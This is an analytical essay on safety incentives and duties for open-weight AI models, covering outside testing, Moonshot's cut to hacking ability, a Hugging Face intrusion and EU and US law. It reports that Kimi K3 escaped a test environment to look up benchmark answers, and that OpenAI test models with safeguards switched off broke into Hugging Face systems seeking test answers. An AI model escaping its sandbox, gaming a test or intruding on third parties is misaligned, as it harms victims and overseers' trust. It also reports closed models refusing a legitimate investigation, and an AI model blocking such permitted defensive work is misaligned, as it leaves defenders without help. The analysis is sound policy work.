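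Casper and colleagues think private companies currently have limited incentives to develop robust safeguards for frontier open models. They point out that any such safeguard will resist only a certain amount of tampering, so researchers may do a lot of work for a small reward. Customers are unlikely to supply the missing incentive, because a safeguard against misuse mostly protects other people. Casper and colleagues did not measure how much companies spend, so their view of the incentives is an expert judgement, but the missing documentation fits it well.

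### Who tested GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Outsiders have done much of the published safety testing on recent open models. SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk, tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and on biology that could be used for medicine or weapons. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. The Next Web reported that SaferAI judged GLM-5.2 only a few months behind Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in these areas, and that Z.ai had published no safety framework for the model.

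CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, likewise found that GLM-5.2 would help develop exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws. Its biology results were less alarming. CAISI found that the model's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive questions than those of American models, which implies that they blocked some. GLM-5.2 also seemed harder to trick into misbehaving than other Chinese open models. SaferAI and CAISI probably asked different questions, so SaferAI's result may not hold for every dangerous biology request. But people who run the model themselves can get around its safeguards.

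According to The Decoder, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute jointly tested Kimi K3 and found that its safeguards did not block exploit development or offensive cyber operations. Private companies run tests too. The security company Irregular tested a self-hosted copy of GLM-5.2 on three sets of hacking tasks in *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*.

Closed models also have weaknesses. FAR.AI, another nonprofit, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards on many subjects) in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But xAI and Google can fix their models after such a finding, whereas CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the weights became available to download.

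These tests help businesses decide whether to use an open model and help governments decide how worried to be. They come too late to replace a developer's own tests before release. They also cost public bodies and nonprofits money that the developer might otherwise have had to spend.

### Moonshot gives up some hacking ability

In October 2026 Moonshot made one of its models less capable so that it would be less dangerous. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reported that the company had removed hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, including from its trial-and-error exercises, but had kept the material on general coding.

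Moonshot measured the effect by training a similar version without these cuts. That version solved 90.5% of the tasks in a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 81% for the released model. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, solved 85.7% in the same test. Moonshot could therefore have released a model that was better at hacking than DeepSeek's, but chose not to.

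This is good evidence that an open developer can accept lower performance to prevent misuse, but the loss was fairly small. The older Kimi K3, published in July, had solved 33.3% of the tasks, and the new training could have raised that score by 57.2 percentage points. Moonshot gave up 9.5 of those points, or about a sixth. The model it released still solved more than twice as many tasks as the older one.

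The cuts to the training data probably left much of K3's hacking knowledge in place. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* says the company made the new model by giving K3 a lot of further training, and leaving material out of that training could not erase what K3 already knew. Casper and colleagues note that models learn most of their core knowledge early and that removing it later is difficult. They also consider it an open question whether filtering can limit hacking without harming defensive security work, which uses many of the same skills.

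Moonshot said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The best closed models set that frontier, so as they improve, Moonshot could release more dangerous models and still keep to its aim. In their safety frameworks, closed developers similarly compare their models with open ones. If each side bases its precautions on the other's models, both can become less careful without either feeling responsible.

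Moonshot also had reasons to look careful. In August, K3 had escaped a test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online. The White House had accused the company of using banned chips. A week before the release, China's government had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware. It is hard to know how much Moonshot would have done without this pressure.

Z.ai also became more cautious. In August it delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, and gave selected security partners access in the meantime, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Moonshot offered K3.1 Pro through its own service before publishing the weights. None of the ten developers in Casper and colleagues' sample had reported releasing its 2025 model in stages, so staged release may be a new practice.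 The delays are still short, and CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 would not have been ready within two weeks of that model's release.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 a closed developer's models caused a security incident at Hugging Face, and an open model helped the company investigate it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) reported that AI agents had broken into part of the company's systems over a weekend and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company's own monitoring, which also uses AI, had detected the attack.

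The company's staff wanted an AI model to work out what the agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading closed models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable, through the developers' APIs. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because the log contained real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

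The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own computers, so they did not have to send the stolen credentials in the log outside the company. The model helped them finish in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. SaferAI had criticised GLM-5.2 for helping with any hacking task it received, but these investigators needed a model that would work with attack code.

OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that its own models had carried out the attack during an internal test of their hacking ability. To measure what they could do, it had reduced their tendency to refuse such tasks and switched off the classifiers that normally screen requests. The models were trying to get the test's answers. One of them was GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI later wrote that a more capable research model, which it had never intended to release, had carried out most of the attack.

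Publishing weights therefore did not cause the intrusion. The episode also does not show that closed developers should remove their safeguards, and Hugging Face said it was not arguing that. The company advised other defenders to choose a capable model they could run themselves and have it ready before an attack.

A closed developer can also loosen restrictions for approved defenders, as OpenAI did by adding Hugging Face to its trusted access programme. This keeps the safeguards in place for everyone else, but a company that has not applied in advance may have to wait for approval during an attack. A company also has to apply to each developer separately, so OpenAI's approval would not have helped with the Claude models.

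Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, has argued that systems built to stop one attack can protect against millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because criminal groups can change their methods in a week, while hospitals need longer. Hugging Face was also an unusually well-prepared victim, because it employs AI specialists and already had computers that could run a very large model.

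Hugging Face did much of the initial safety work itself, including detecting the intrusion, containing it and rebuilding its systems. Once OpenAI identified itself, it helped with the investigation, reported the software flaws its models had found, and arranged for two research nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour. It also tightened its internal controls, which somewhat slowed its research. If an anonymous criminal had used an open model instead, Hugging Face would have had nobody to ask for any of this.

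### How European law divides the duties

The EU's AI Act assigns duties to the developers of general-purpose models, people who modify these models, companies that build them into products, and deployers, the organisations that use the products. It exempts open-source models from some of these duties, but PPC Land explains that the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, meaning risk that could affect society as a whole. A developer also loses the exemption if it makes money from the model, for example by charging for commercial use.

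The EU AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which also covers the rules for those who modify a model. They become responsible as providers only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

| Who | When the duties apply | Main duties |
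|---|---|---|
| Developer of an ordinary open model | The licence is free and open, and the developer does not make money from the model | Respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data |
| Developer of a model with systemic risk, open or closed | Presumed above 10^25 training operations | Test the model, reduce serious risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents |
| Modifier | The modification takes more than a third of the original training computation | Document the modification |
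| Company that builds an AI product | The product talks to people or generates content | Make clear that people are dealing with AI, and mark its output so that software can recognise it |
| Deployer | The organisation publishes deepfakes or AI-written text on public affairs, or uses AI to recognise emotions | Tell the people affected |

The rule for modifiers is convenient for small businesses, but it depends on how much computation a modification uses, not on how dangerous the modified model is. If training a model took 3 × 10^25 operations, someone could use up to 10^25 more to change it without becoming a provider. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less than that. Someone who removes them may break other laws by using the model or helping someone else use it, but will usually have no duties under these rules for having changed it.

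Deployers' duties are also narrow. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) describes the disclosure rules that took effect on 2 August 2026 and notes that the EU has postponed its stricter rules for high-risk uses. Those will apply to stand-alone systems from December 2027 and to AI inside regulated products from August 2028. Until then, a company that uses an open model for a high-risk purpose has fewer legal duties than it would have had under the Act's original timetable.

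The European Commission gained its main enforcement powers over general-purpose models on the same day in August. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). For Anthropic, 3% would be about $2 billion at the annualized rate of its third-quarter revenue. The Commission can also order an open developer to stop offering a model, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

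Companies that build on a model can complain to the EU's AI Office if its developer gives them inadequate documentation or security. This gives users a part in monitoring, as Ostrom recommended. But the EU still depends heavily on what developers choose to disclose. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face intrusion from a company's blog post.

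### American proposals for a safe harbour

In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a legal safe harbour for researchers, in which AI companies would promise not to sue or ban people who test their models in good faith. Casper and colleagues report that some major open-weight developers still do not consistently offer this protection, and that some even put legal or technical obstacles in researchers' way. An open developer cannot cut off a researcher who has already downloaded its model, but a threat to sue over the licence could still discourage testing. Outsiders do much of the testing on open models, so a safe harbour would be an easy way to get more testing done.

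Other proposals would protect developers. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would shield AI developers from some lawsuits over mistakes made when professionals such as doctors use their products. In return, developers would have to publish information about how their models work. A California bill from the same year, SB 813, proposed some legal protection for developers certified by approved private bodies.

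Protection of this kind can increase or reduce safety work. Suppose a developer expects to pay $30 million in damages, and tests that cost $10 million would lower that to $25 million. It would not pay for the tests, because they cost more than they save. If the law exempted developers that ran the tests from all damages, the developer would run them. But it would have no financial reason to do more, even if a further $1 million could prevent a lot of harm.

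The conditions would also affect open and closed developers differently. Most open developers could not qualify if they had to watch for misuse after release. They could qualify if they only had to test the model beforehand and publish the results, but a closed developer might then get the same protection without monitoring its customers.

### What closed developers get from open research

Work on open models can make closed ones cheaper to protect. In 2025 O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute filtered material related to biological threats out of training data and trained models on the rest. The resulting models had much less knowledge of the subject, and adding that knowledge took far more retraining than undoing earlier kinds of safeguards. Casper and colleagues report that the filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as the training. If a closed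 developer spent $500 million on computing power for a training run, a similar filter would cost it less than $5 million.

A closed developer can adopt the filtering method without paying for the experiments that led to it, but it still has to get the method working on its own models. OpenAI researchers found one version ineffective on gpt-oss. O'Brien and colleagues' filter also removed many harmless documents, and their models could still answer dangerous questions when given a text containing the answer. A closed developer can use classifiers to catch such requests, so it may get more lasting protection from filtering than an open developer does.

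O'Brien and colleagues trained their own models from scratch for the filtering experiments, which required full control over the training data as well as access to weights. Studying a company's open-weight model is cheaper but answers fewer questions. With DeepSeek's R1, for example, independent researchers could examine the inner workings of a model close to the frontier, but not its training data.

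A closed developer with a fixed safety target may respond to free research by cutting its own, as the clients in Tsoy's model do less safety training when their provider does more. But a cheap new method can also make further work worthwhile. Anthropic published filtering experiments in the same month as O'Brien and colleagues, so it had not left the subject to others. It has also worked with AE Studio on safer open models, so some of the help goes from closed developers to open models.

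### Testing, monitoring, repair and liability

Closed developers still do most of the testing on their own models, and there is little sign that open releases have led them to do less. Open developers share the testing of their models with government institutes, nonprofits and security companies, which often start only after the weights are out. American policy has reinforced this difference. The Next Web reported that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing hacking risks covered certain closed models but apparently no open ones. Closed developers may reasonably find this unfair, but it doesn't justify skipping the review.

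Responsibility for monitoring shifts much more clearly to whoever runs the model. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* points out that an organisation running GLM-5.2 itself has to control access, keep logs, watch for misuse and enforce its own policies. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to decide who will monitor an AI agent, and who can stop it, before connecting it to real systems. Many businesses can do this, but criminals won't monitor themselves. Closed developers generally still monitor their own customers, but as customers move to open models, that monitoring covers a smaller share of all AI use. On OpenRouter, that share fell to less than a third in 2026.

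Whoever runs an open model has to fix it. The developer can publish a better version, and a host can install it for its customers, but people can keep using the old one. K3 is still available, although Moonshot has released K3.1 Pro. Closed developers still have to fix their own models, and they probably have more to fix when researchers find a weakness in an open model that closed models share.

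Liability is the least settled of the four. European law gives developers of the most capable models similar duties whether or not they publish the weights, but gives very few duties to most of those who modify the models. American law doesn't divide duties this way, and a victim may be unable to find the person who modified or misused an open model. A closed developer is much easier to find and usually has more money. It also has contracts with its customers and keeps records that a court can demand. It therefore has a good reason to keep a safeguard even after an open model offers the same capability without one, at least where it expects a court to hold it responsible for the harm.
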